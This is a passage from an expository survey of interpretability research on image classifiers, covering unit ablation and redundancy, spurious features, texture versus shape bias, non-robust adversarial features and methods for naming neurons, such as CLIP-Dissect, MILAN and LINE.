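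| Units removed | Airplanes recognised |
|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | All |
| A and C | All |
| B and C | All |
| A and B | None |

Units B and C have the same activations and match the label equally well, and removing either one alone has no effect. But after A is removed, removing B stops the network from recognising airplanes, while removing C still has no effect.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfect backup and an irrelevant component can be indistinguishable as long as the rest of the network is intact. Their experiments used language models. In GPT-2-small, three components help the model complete a sentence with the right person's name. The right name's lead over the wrong one was 2.57, and removing all three components reduced it by only 0.28 because eight backups compensated. Removing these eight as well did 1.9 times as much damage as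 the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by measuring how much the effect of removing each component grew once the three main ones were gone. Scores based on this growth ranked a known backup above another component 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary one-at-a-time ablation and 50 per cent for guessing. The figure fell to 40 per cent when they first removed other groups of three whose loss did similar damage, so the method was detecting backups for the three main components rather than a general weakness in a damaged network.

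Kousar and Zia found a related effect in vision. Removing all the blocks of one type from MambaVision reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. The losses compounded far less under changes of the same size with shuffled content, so the blocks seem to jointly carry information that single-block tests don't detect.

Training can also spread the information for a class across many units. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet to classify scenes while randomly switching off half the channels in its last convolutional layer for each batch of pictures, a technique called dropout. Its accuracy was 2 per cent lower than usual. Removing a single unit from that layer reduced accuracy on any one class much less than it did in the usual network, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a concept.

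Redundancy is a good reason not to dismiss a unit after removing it alone. But it could excuse any unit that fails the test, so it needs evidence of its own. For the airplane units, a suitable experiment would have four parts:

1. Choose the units by their match with "airplane" on one set of pictures.
2. Using other pictures, remove the units one at a time, then all together, and then test each one again with the others already gone.
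3. Remove random groups of active units from the same layer, with the same number of units and a disturbance of the same size.
4. Compare the losses on scenes that contain airplanes with those on similar scenes that do not.

If the units are redundant, removing one should do little harm, while removing all of them should do much more harm than removing a random group, mainly on pictures with airplanes. If the network does not use them, removing them all should do no more harm than removing a random group. Even then, the network might represent airplanes through a mixture of units that do not individually match the label. Applying Harding's test for use to the whole layer would check for this.

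### Removing units chosen by their label

Some recent studies have carried out parts of this experiment for broad categories. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet pictures without their labels. They then used pictures from brain-imaging research to locate units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. To measure recognition, they added a final layer and trained it on ImageNet's class labels. The correct class was among this layer's top five answers 61.5 per cent of the time on average.

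Setting each group of units to zero produced a different pattern of losses over the 1,000 classes. The correlation between two groups' patterns averaged 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21. General damage to the network would tend to hurt the same vulnerable classes each time, so these low correlations are good evidence that the groups have distinct roles. The conclusion is a little limited because the experimenters added the layer that uses the units to name classes.

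AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, found an even clearer separation in a modern model that handles images, sound and text. When they suppressed the 10 per cent of units in its vision component that were most selective for faces, the model could identify almost no faces but kept most of its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for one of the other categories barely affected face identification. When they instead pushed 15 per cent of the face units towards the activations that faces produce, the model reported a face in nearly every picture, whatever it showed. The same intervention had much weaker effects for the other three categories.

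Suppressing these units shows that the model needs them to identify faces, and activating them shows that they can produce the answer "face" when no face is present. Together, these results are better evidence that the model uses the units to recognise faces than a loss of accuracy alone would be. The model is unusual because AlKhamissi and colleagues had trained it further to place units with similar responses close together. They note that researchers can do similar experiments on ordinary models, where selective units are more scattered. "Face" is also a much broader label than the name of a bird species or a type of lamp, so the results may not hold for narrower labels.

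Researchers can also choose channels by the part of a picture they represent. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports a test in which researchers ranked an image classifier's channels by how strongly they concentrated on the tail of one Birman cat. When the researchers removed 70 per cent of the channels, the probability of the correct class was 0.61 if they started with the channels most concentrated on the tail, 0.83 if they removed channels in random order, and 0.88 if they started with the least concentrated. The ranking also worked on other pictures of the breed. The comparison with random order makes this a fairer test than the EuroSAT one, but a channel that concentrates on the tail might respond to fur or to an edge against the background.

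## Whether accurate classification shows that a network has the concept

Many people infer that networks have human concepts from how well they classify images, without measuring any units. They argue that telling dogs from everything else requires the concept "dog", so a network that can do this about as well as people must have the concept. Freiesleben finds this reasoning widespread in machine learning, where it encourages researchers to look for "dog" units.

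Freiesleben thinks networks often come close to the best possible predictor, which names the most probable class for each picture. But many different computations can produce the same answers, and the best predictor is defined only for pictures that can occur in the data. Two networks could both match it on ImageNet photographs and still disagree about an unusual picture.

The weaker premise is that the task requires the concept. In Freiesleben's example, a network could tell sweaters from shoes without using their defining shapes. It could use other cues that people also notice, such as pleats and shoelaces. It could also use typical knitted textures, which people rarely rely on, or colours and backgrounds that happen to differ between the two sets of pictures. Accuracy is evidence that the network has the human concept only to the extent that textures, colours and backgrounds would not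 be enough to classify the pictures.

### Transfer to new tasks

Transfer learning gives the argument some support. Engineers often take a network trained on ImageNet, keep most of its layers and train it briefly on a new task, and this works well even with few new pictures. Freiesleben concludes that such networks cannot have learned only spurious features, because quirks of one dataset would be useless for another.

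This is a good reply to the view that networks learn only quirks. It does not show that the reusable features are the ones people use, since knitted textures would help identify sweaters in almost any collection of photographs.

Success also depends on the new task. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the shapes of objects but replaced their textures. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the original pictures and another on the repainted ones. The table shows how often the correct class was among each network's top five answers.

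| Training pictures | Tested on originals | Tested on repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Repainted | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The first network had trained on photographs, but what it learned helped it little once the surfaces changed. The second network recognised most ordinary photographs, although it had never trained on any.

### Output units and their class names

If accurate classification gives any unit a human concept, the output units are the best candidates, because training assigns each of them a class. Oikarinen and colleagues used these assignments when they compared ways of scoring how well a description fits a unit. They tested the scores on units with known descriptions, taking an output unit's class name as its correct description. They scored every pairing of a unit with a description from a list and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest.

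Comparing scores this way is reasonable because the class name only has to fit better than the other names on the list. "Hummingbird" should score higher than "school bus" even if the "hummingbird" unit also responds to bird feeders. The comparison can work even when output units are imperfect detectors of their classes, so it cannot show that they are perfect ones.

### What contributes to a class score

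An output unit's activation, or class score, is usually a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used this to find out what the class scores of a ResNet-50 depend on. The network had undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on pictures altered to mislead it. The units of such networks tend to be easier to interpret.

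For each class, Singla and Feizi took the pictures that the network assigned to it and calculated each unit's mean activation. They multiplied this by the unit's weight to get its average contribution to the class score, and kept the five units that contributed most. For each unit, five crowd workers looked at the five pictures that activated it most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and at versions altered to activate it even more. The workers judged whether the unit responded to part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose one of the last two, the feature counted as spurious for that class.

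The study covered 232 classes and found 160 spurious features among 1,160, spread over 93 classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended it to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features among 5,000, spread over 357 classes, including 15 classes for which all five features were spurious.

About seven in eight of the leading features were therefore part of the object, which gives some support to the view that output units respond to what their names describe. The true share of spurious features could be higher, because Singla and Feizi found more of them among features ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked first, and a layer of this network has 2,048 units. A spurious feature can also be a good detector of something else. One unit that seems to respond to mountains was spurious for marmots and skis but not for valleys and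 volcanoes.

Singla and Feizi then tested whether ordinary networks, without adversarial training, depend on the same features. They added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much accuracy fell. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4 per cent of pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a region of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

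Water usually fills more of a picture than a duck's head, so adding noise to the water might disrupt classification more. Singla and Feizi found similar results when they made the total noise about equal. But they tested each feature on the pictures in which it was strongest, so the water test used the pictures with the most prominent water. The result for drakes shows that the network depends heavily on water in those pictures, but it may depend less on water in others.

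### Pictures without the object

A network that uses water as evidence for a duck might still predict "duck" only when a duck is present. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for features that could make a classifier predict a class when the object was absent.

They also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but examined combinations of units. For each class, they weighted each unit in the last hidden layer by its influence on the class score, then used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the class's training pictures differ in that layer. The score is then a constant plus one contribution from each component. To see what a component responds to, they adjusted a plain grey image to increase that component's contribution.

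A researcher looked at ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the synthesised image and the strongest training pictures consistently showed something other than the class object and the highlighted regions were mainly off the object. A second person checked the results, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for pictures that contained a spurious feature but not the object. Their own network and three standard classifiers all misclassified some of these pictures, labelling bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. The feeder mistake has an obvious source, since about 15 per cent of the hummingbird training pictures show a feeder and another 15 per cent show part of one.

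The classifiers must choose one of 1,000 classes, and "bird feeder" is not among them, so "hummingbird" may be a fair guess for an empty feeder. But the missing class does not explain why they also called pictures of bees on a feeder hummingbirds, since "bee" is a class.

To compare more classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features. They scored each classifier by the probability that it gives a higher class probability to a real example, such as a hummingbird, than to a picture with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. The table shows some of the results. The larger version of ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders.

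| Classifier | Training before ImageNet's 1,000 classes | ImageNet accuracy | Score on spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |

A network's accuracy does not reliably predict how much it relies on spurious features. When both were trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ConvNeXt-L was more accurate than ViT-B but relied more on spurious features. Training first on the larger version of ImageNet reduced this reliance in both networks, perhaps partly because some of the objects they had used as spurious cues had their own labels there.

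Neuhaus and colleagues kept only pictures that at least two of their four classifiers assigned to the wrong class, so the scores do not measure how often a classifier would mislabel an ordinary picture of a feeder. The pictures do show that more than one network makes these mistakes.

These mistakes can raise accuracy on the benchmark. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive contributions of spurious components from their own network, its score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. Some of the correct answers it lost were for classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", whose objects are often not visible in the cropped test pictures. The network had been classifying these pictures correctly without seeing the object, so that part of the task did not require recognising it.

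People also use context to recognise objects, so a network that uses it may still have the concept. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick hidden by the glare of its own flame. The flame is good evidence of a match, but someone with the concept also knows that the flame is not the match and that a candle can burn without a match beneath it. A classifier that labels graffiti as a freight car seems not to distinguish the graffiti from the car.

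### Texture or shape

Even features that belong to the object may differ from the ones people use. In networks called BagNets, each unit can respond only to a small patch of the picture, so the network cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct ImageNet class among its top five answers 70.0 per cent of the time, and that one limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels did so 86.4 per cent of the time. The smaller patch covers about one six-hundredth of a picture measuring 224 by 224 pixels. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without representing the overall shape of any object.

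To find out what ordinary networks use to classify images, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. The table counts only the answers that matched the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
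| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures, it chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The preference for texture therefore comes at least partly from the training pictures and is not built into the architecture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the elephant skin filled the background as well as the cat, so the texture covered more of the picture, and that the borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of shape. They add that people answered by clicking on icons showing outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

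Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. They used 800 pictures from 16 categories and compared the networks with 20 people. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

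| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people.

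The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, giving 3 points for matching texture, 2 for matching shape, and at most 1 to categories that match neither. Given a cat with elephant skin, it will always answer "elephant". But blurring away the skin texture of an ordinary cat still leaves "cat" with 2 points for shape, more than any other category gets. This network would show a complete preference for texture in the first experiment and no reliance on it in the second.

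The two studies also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics as a texture, including many bottles side by side. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for fine surface detail and repeated patterns, and would count the outline of each small bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by the curve of the neck would therefore seem to rely on texture in the first study and on shape in the second.

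The suppression was also unequal. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture at nearly the same setting, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. The larger loss therefore does not reliably show that local shape matters more than texture, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of suppression is complete.

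Both studies still suggest that networks with basic training depend more than people do on small-scale detail. The two ResNet-50s in the second study are further evidence against inferring concepts from accuracy. They have the same architecture and scored 95 and 93 per cent on unaltered pictures, but shuffling the pieces reduced one network's accuracy nearly twice as much as the other's.

### Patterns that people do not see

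Networks can also use patterns that people do not notice. Adversarial examples are pictures altered in ways too small for people to see, but which cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. In a well-known case that Freiesleben describes, added noise makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such errors come from patterns that predict the class, rather than from random faults.

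They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

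Suppose *f* is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. If the allowed changes can shift *f* by at most 0.2, the worst-case average is 0.8, so the feature is robust. If they can shift it by 1.5, the worst-case average is −0.5. The feature predicts the class perfectly on unaltered pictures, but an adversary can reverse its sign.

To test whether classifiers learn such non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only these features could be of much use:

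1. Take a picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the picture very slightly until a standard classifier calls it a cat.
3. Label the changed picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary ones with their normal labels.

To a person, nearly all the training labels look wrong, so a network that learned from features people can see would learn almost nothing useful. Yet the new networks classified ordinary pictures with good accuracy. The slight changes to the training images must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

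The experiment shows that such patterns exist and are enough for fairly accurate classification, but not that all adversarial examples depend on them. Ilyas and colleagues cite a case that does not, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular trained network. The patterns are also not necessarily foreign to human vision. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with robust features and may be easier to interpret than they look.

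Both surveys of spurious features would probably have missed these patterns, because the researchers searched with adversarially trained networks and asked people to recognise the resulting features. Neuhaus and colleagues chose such a network because the same procedure on a standard one would produce images that look like meaningless noise. The surveys' counts therefore include only the spurious features that people can recognise.

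### The same output from different networks

Each of these networks would misclassify some picture, such as an empty bird feeder or a cat with elephant skin. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of networks that no such test could distinguish, because their outputs are practically the same for every possible input.

Each network draws a single picture. Its inputs are a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and its outputs are the pixel's colour values. The first network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose the pictures they liked from small sets and a program then made random changes to the networks that drew them. Repeated rounds of this produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture and new random weights in the usual way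 to reproduce the skull, pixel by pixel.

Since the inputs are only positions, one can also display any hidden unit's activation as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, most of these pictures were symmetrical from early layers onwards, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, they were irregular patchworks, and symmetry appeared only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time, changing some weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

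Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, meaning that it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several separate mechanisms and mixes things that ought to be independent. Since a different choice of directions, such as a rotation of a layer's units, might reveal hidden order, they also tried principal component analysis and changes along random directions, but the disorder remained.

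One such pair is enough to show that correct outputs do not determine how a network is organised inside. Whether the trained network lacks the concept of symmetry depends on what having a concept requires. If it only requires giving the right answer for every input, both networks have the concept. But if it requires a single part that plays the concept's role, as it does in claims about units, even perfect performance does not show whether a network has the concept.

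Researchers do not yet know how common such disorder is in image classifiers. The skull networks are tiny, and the comparison favours Picbreeder, because its network produced the original picture that the other had to copy. People had also selected the Picbreeder network's ancestors by eye, and Kumar and colleagues note that people are drawn to symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is indirect. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three attempts, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had more than one mechanism for adding. GPT-4 gets such sums right, which could mean either that its mechanisms have merged or that it has enough separate ones to cover all the cases. Kumar and colleagues present their view as a hypothesis and accept that more data or other training methods might remove the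 problem.

A follow-up study, *Are UFOs Real?*, supports the idea that training methods matter. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network to compress the first one's activations, and trained the first to make this easier. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular hidden units, with nearly the same output as before.

They also tried the method on a small network with a language-model architecture, which had to learn division in modular arithmetic. With the method, the network typically reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about one-twelfth as many training steps. The internal organisation of a network may therefore affect how quickly it learns, even when the final accuracy is the same. Neither experiment involved recognising objects in photographs, so we don't yet know whether the method would give a classifier more human-like concepts.

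### Human concepts, other concepts and proxies

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. He cites concept activation vectors as evidence for human concepts, and the work of Ilyas and colleagues as evidence for non-human ones. He suspects that, for prediction alone, the useful concepts people do not use far outnumber the ones they do.

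On this view, a classifier could have the right features and something like the concept "panda", and still go wrong because it gives other features too much weight. Freiesleben thinks a panda's shape should overrule a texture that looks like a gibbon's.

The line between human and non-human concepts may also move. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use non-robust features in their own categories if they could recognise them. If a scientist learned to see such a feature and named it, it would become a human concept by Freiesleben's definition, even though the network had not changed.

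The philosopher F. J. Boge denies that networks learn concepts. According to Freiesleben's summary of Boge's 2023 paper, networks develop "functional concept proxies". A proxy supports the same inferences as a concept in certain contexts, but does not capture the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. Boge accepts that some proxies may stand in for scientific concepts that nobody has yet formed.

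The hummingbird classifier fits this description. For most ImageNet photographs, its output is as good a basis as a person's judgement for concluding "this is a hummingbird", but this is not true for a photograph of a feeder with bees. Someone with the concept would also know that a hummingbird is an animal, that it can leave the feeder and that the feeder will still be there. Choosing among 1,000 labels does not require a network to learn any of this.

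But a proxy and a poorly learned concept can be hard to tell apart. Freiesleben allows that people learn concepts by degrees, like a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. If a classifier stopped confusing feeders with hummingbirds after training on the larger ImageNet, someone who thinks networks learn concepts could say that its concept had improved, and Boge could say that its proxy now worked in more contexts. The two views would differ in their predictions only if their proponents specified which relations to other concepts a network must capture to have the concept. Researchers could then test for those relations directly.

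### What an output unit is supposed to indicate

Another defence of the class name accepts that the network makes all these errors. According to teleosemantic theories in philosophy, what a state represents depends on its function, which may come from evolution or learning. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still represents the tank as full, even when it isn't, because its function is to indicate the fuel level. Similarly, training adjusted the "hummingbird" output unit to be active for hummingbirds. Its response to a feeder would then misrepresent the feeder as a hummingbird, rather than correctly represent it as "hummingbird or feeder".

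This is an advantage because it offers a solution to the disjunction problem for output units and justifies treating the class name as the correct description of a unit even when the unit's activations do not match it perfectly. It also explains why accuracy is relevant, since accuracy measures how well a network's output units perform their function.

It is hard to say exactly what function training gives a network's units. Training rewards agreement with labels, some of which are wrong, and even correct labels may leave a unit's function unclear. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, hummingbird feeders appear in the training set only in pictures labelled "hummingbird". Training therefore never penalised the "hummingbird" unit for responding to a feeder, and the unit's training history fits "hummingbird or feeder" as well as it fits "hummingbird".

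A defender can argue that the output unit is meant to indicate hummingbirds, not feeders, because the people who built the dataset wanted a label for hummingbirds. But that purpose comes from the designers' intentions, not from anything the network has learned. The unit has the same purpose before training, when its weights are random and it can recognise nothing. The purpose gives researchers a standard for judging the unit's errors, but they still need tests, such as pictures of empty feeders, to find out how well the unit meets it.

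The defence also does not extend easily to hidden units. The units in a concept bottleneck model are trained on their own labels, so a crown-colour unit that indicates blue for a yellow-crowned jay is wrong. But nobody trained unit 150 to indicate airplanes. If training gave it any function, it was to reduce the scene classifier's errors, and responding to wings, tail fins or pale shapes on tarmac might have done that just as well.

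## What the annotation vocabulary leaves out

Unit 150 could get the name "airplane" only because the list of labels included airplanes. If the unit responds to pale shapes on tarmac, which few datasets label, the procedure would still return the best match on the list. The argument from labels to representation therefore needs its fifth premise, that the labels cover what the network encodes.

A hypothetical unit might be active whenever a picture shows steam, while the dataset has labels for trains, kettles and water but none for steam.

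| Picture | Unit active | "Train" | "Kettle" | "Water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam train in a station | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steam train on a bridge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electric train | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boiling kettle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold kettle on a shelf | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot spring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bookshelf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The IoU is 2/5 (0.40) for "train" and 1/5 (0.20) for each of the other labels, so a method that returns the highest-scoring label would label this a train unit. This is a nearest-label error, in which the method returns the closest label on the list because the right one is missing. Searching for formulas would not fix it, since "train OR kettle OR water" raises the IoU to 4/7 (0.57) but still does not include steam.

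Suppose four pictures that activate a unit all show steam, but no single label matches the unit's activations with an IoU of at least 0.5. A researcher who required such a match would leave the unit unnamed and might count it as uninterpretable, even though anyone who looked at the pictures would probably notice the steam.

### How much depends on the list

A test by Oikarinen and Weng (2022) in *CLIP-Dissect* shows how large the error can be. They applied their naming method to the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, taking each unit's class name as the correct answer. They changed only the list of candidate names, keeping the network and pictures the same. The table shows how similar in meaning the chosen names were to the class names, as measured by a language model, where 1 is a perfect match.

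| Candidate names | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's labels | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet's 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

The method chose exactly the right name for 95 per cent of the units when the class names were on the list, so most of the shortfall with the other lists must come from the lists themselves. Some of the lower scores are harmless, since "dog" is a correct but general name for a terrier unit. But a list of 3,000 common words did no better than Broden's roughly 1,200 labels, so a longer list helps only if it adds the right words.

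Hidden units have no class name to check a label against, but researchers sometimes find a better label later. *LINE* describes a ResNet unit labelled "pool table" from the ImageNet class names. Generated pictures of weightlifting, which is not an ImageNet class, activated the unit more strongly.

### Units without a name

A low score doesn't show why a unit matches no label. The unit may respond to several unrelated things, to nothing consistent, or to something nobody annotated, as the steam unit does.

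Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, argue that some units have no well-defined function and that naming them is misleading. So before naming a unit, they divide the 99th percentile of its activations by the median, and they keep the unit only if the ratio is high enough. If a unit's 99th percentile is 6 and its median is 0.5, the ratio is 12, so a few pictures activate it far more than a typical picture does.

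This test has the advantage of needing no labels, but it favours units that respond to rare things. A unit that responded perfectly to sky would have a high median on any dataset of mostly outdoor photographs, so it could fail the test despite having an obvious name.

The number of named units in a layer can be too low because the vocabulary lacks labels for what some units detect. It can also be too high because a unit wrongly given the nearest available label still counts as a success.

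### Describing units without annotated pictures

Open-vocabulary methods try to avoid both errors by letting researchers use words that no annotator has applied to the pictures. Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, relies on the image-text model CLIP, which converts a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase that fit each other get similar lists. The method has three steps:

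1. Use CLIP to score how well each word on a chosen list fits each picture in the probe dataset.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each picture.
3. Choose the word whose scores best match the activations.

For the third step, Oikarinen and Weng's preferred formula uses the 100 pictures that activate the unit most. A word scores higher if it fits these pictures and lower if it would fit any unit's pictures. In simplified form, the score is log *p*(word | the unit's pictures) − log *p*(word), where *p*(word) is an average over all the units in the layer. If "dog" has a probability of 0.3 for this unit and 0.03 on average, its score is log 10, or 2.3. If "animal" has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, its score is log 2, or 0.7, so the method chooses "dog" although "animal" fits the pictures slightly better.

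The method named the units of five ResNet-50 layers in under four minutes, while Network Dissection needed more than four hours. It still depends on human descriptions, because someone has to supply the list of words and people wrote much of the text that CLIP learned from. Oikarinen and Weng also used ImageNet's class labels to decide which scoring formula worked best.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list of labels with free-form descriptions. They showed crowd workers the 15 pictures that most activated a unit, with the active regions marked, and asked what these had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. The researchers then trained a captioning model on the 60,000 descriptions to describe other units. Their method, MILAN, can produce phrases such as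 "splashes of water", for which Broden has no clear equivalent.

But MILAN depends on annotations even more directly than CLIP-Dissect does. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron descriptions, points out that MILAN's need for a specially labelled dataset limits its use on other tasks. When Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. This is the same kind of error as choosing the nearest label from a list, although MILAN has no explicit list.

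MILAN's performance also depends on what its descriptions are compared with. They agreed with people's descriptions better than Network Dissection's names did on all four networks that Hernandez and colleagues held out. But on Oikarinen and Weng's output units, the two methods' labels were about equally similar to the class names, at 0.28 for MILAN and 0.30 for Network Dissection. MILAN has an advantage in the first test because it learned to imitate such descriptions, and a disadvantage in the second because it writes a phrase where the answer is a single name.

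Neither method checks whether a unit's active regions line up with the named object. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) restores this check without human outlines. A user lists concepts, and a segmentation model labels each pixel with the most probable one. The usual search for formulas then runs on the outlines these labels form. For the strongest activations of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, the formulas had an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas found using human annotations.

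Users can add a missing concept and run the search again, which takes much less work than annotating a dataset by hand. But if the concept list lacks "steam", the segmentation model may label the pixels of a steam cloud "water" or "train". The outlines would then contain the nearest-label error before anyone compared them with a unit.

### Testing proposed names on generated pictures

LINE adds a way to revise a unit's name. It begins with ImageNet's 1,000 class names and finds which classes activate the unit most. A language model is given the five best names, five random ones and their scores, and proposes a new concept. An image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on these becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE selects the highest-scoring name overall.

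On average, 25 per cent of LINE's final names were not on the starting list of 1,000 ImageNet classes, which shows that the list was too narrow. The rest were still on it. Some of these may be right, since the tested layers were close to the output, but the starting list may also have limited the search. For one unit, the researchers think LINE missed "graduation attire" because none of the starting labels were related to it.

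On the CoSy benchmark, LINE's names for units scored 0.95 on average, where 1 means that every generated picture of the named concept activates the unit more than any control picture does. The researchers also used an image-text model to score how well each name fitted every picture in a dataset, and correlated these scores with the unit's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation of the four methods compared, but it was only about 0.05. Noise in the image-text scores may explain part of this, and rare concepts tend to give low correlations. Even so, a name can identify pictures that strongly activate a unit and still be of little use for predicting its activations on other pictures.

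Ji and colleagues also use generated pictures, but mainly to reject candidate names. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the pictures that activated it most yielded two candidate names, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of the beards had an activation rate of 26 per cent and those of the coats 98 per cent, so only the second name passed. In a ResNet-50, the names from their method had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. That comparison favours their method because it had already used the same kind of test to discard bad names. On output units with known class names, the two methods were almost equal.

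### Which model supplies the words

In these methods, the models that caption, match or generate pictures limit the vocabulary, rather than the annotated dataset. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect works well only on pictures and concepts that CLIP handles well, and may fail on, for example, astronomical images. LINE needs a language model that can propose the right concept and an image generator that can draw it, and its developers expect these requirements to be a problem for medical and satellite images.

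The limits are much wider with CLIP than with Broden, but harder to see. Anyone can look through Broden's labels and find that "steam" is missing, whereas finding out if CLIP can recognise a particular kind of cloud or cell takes a separate experiment.

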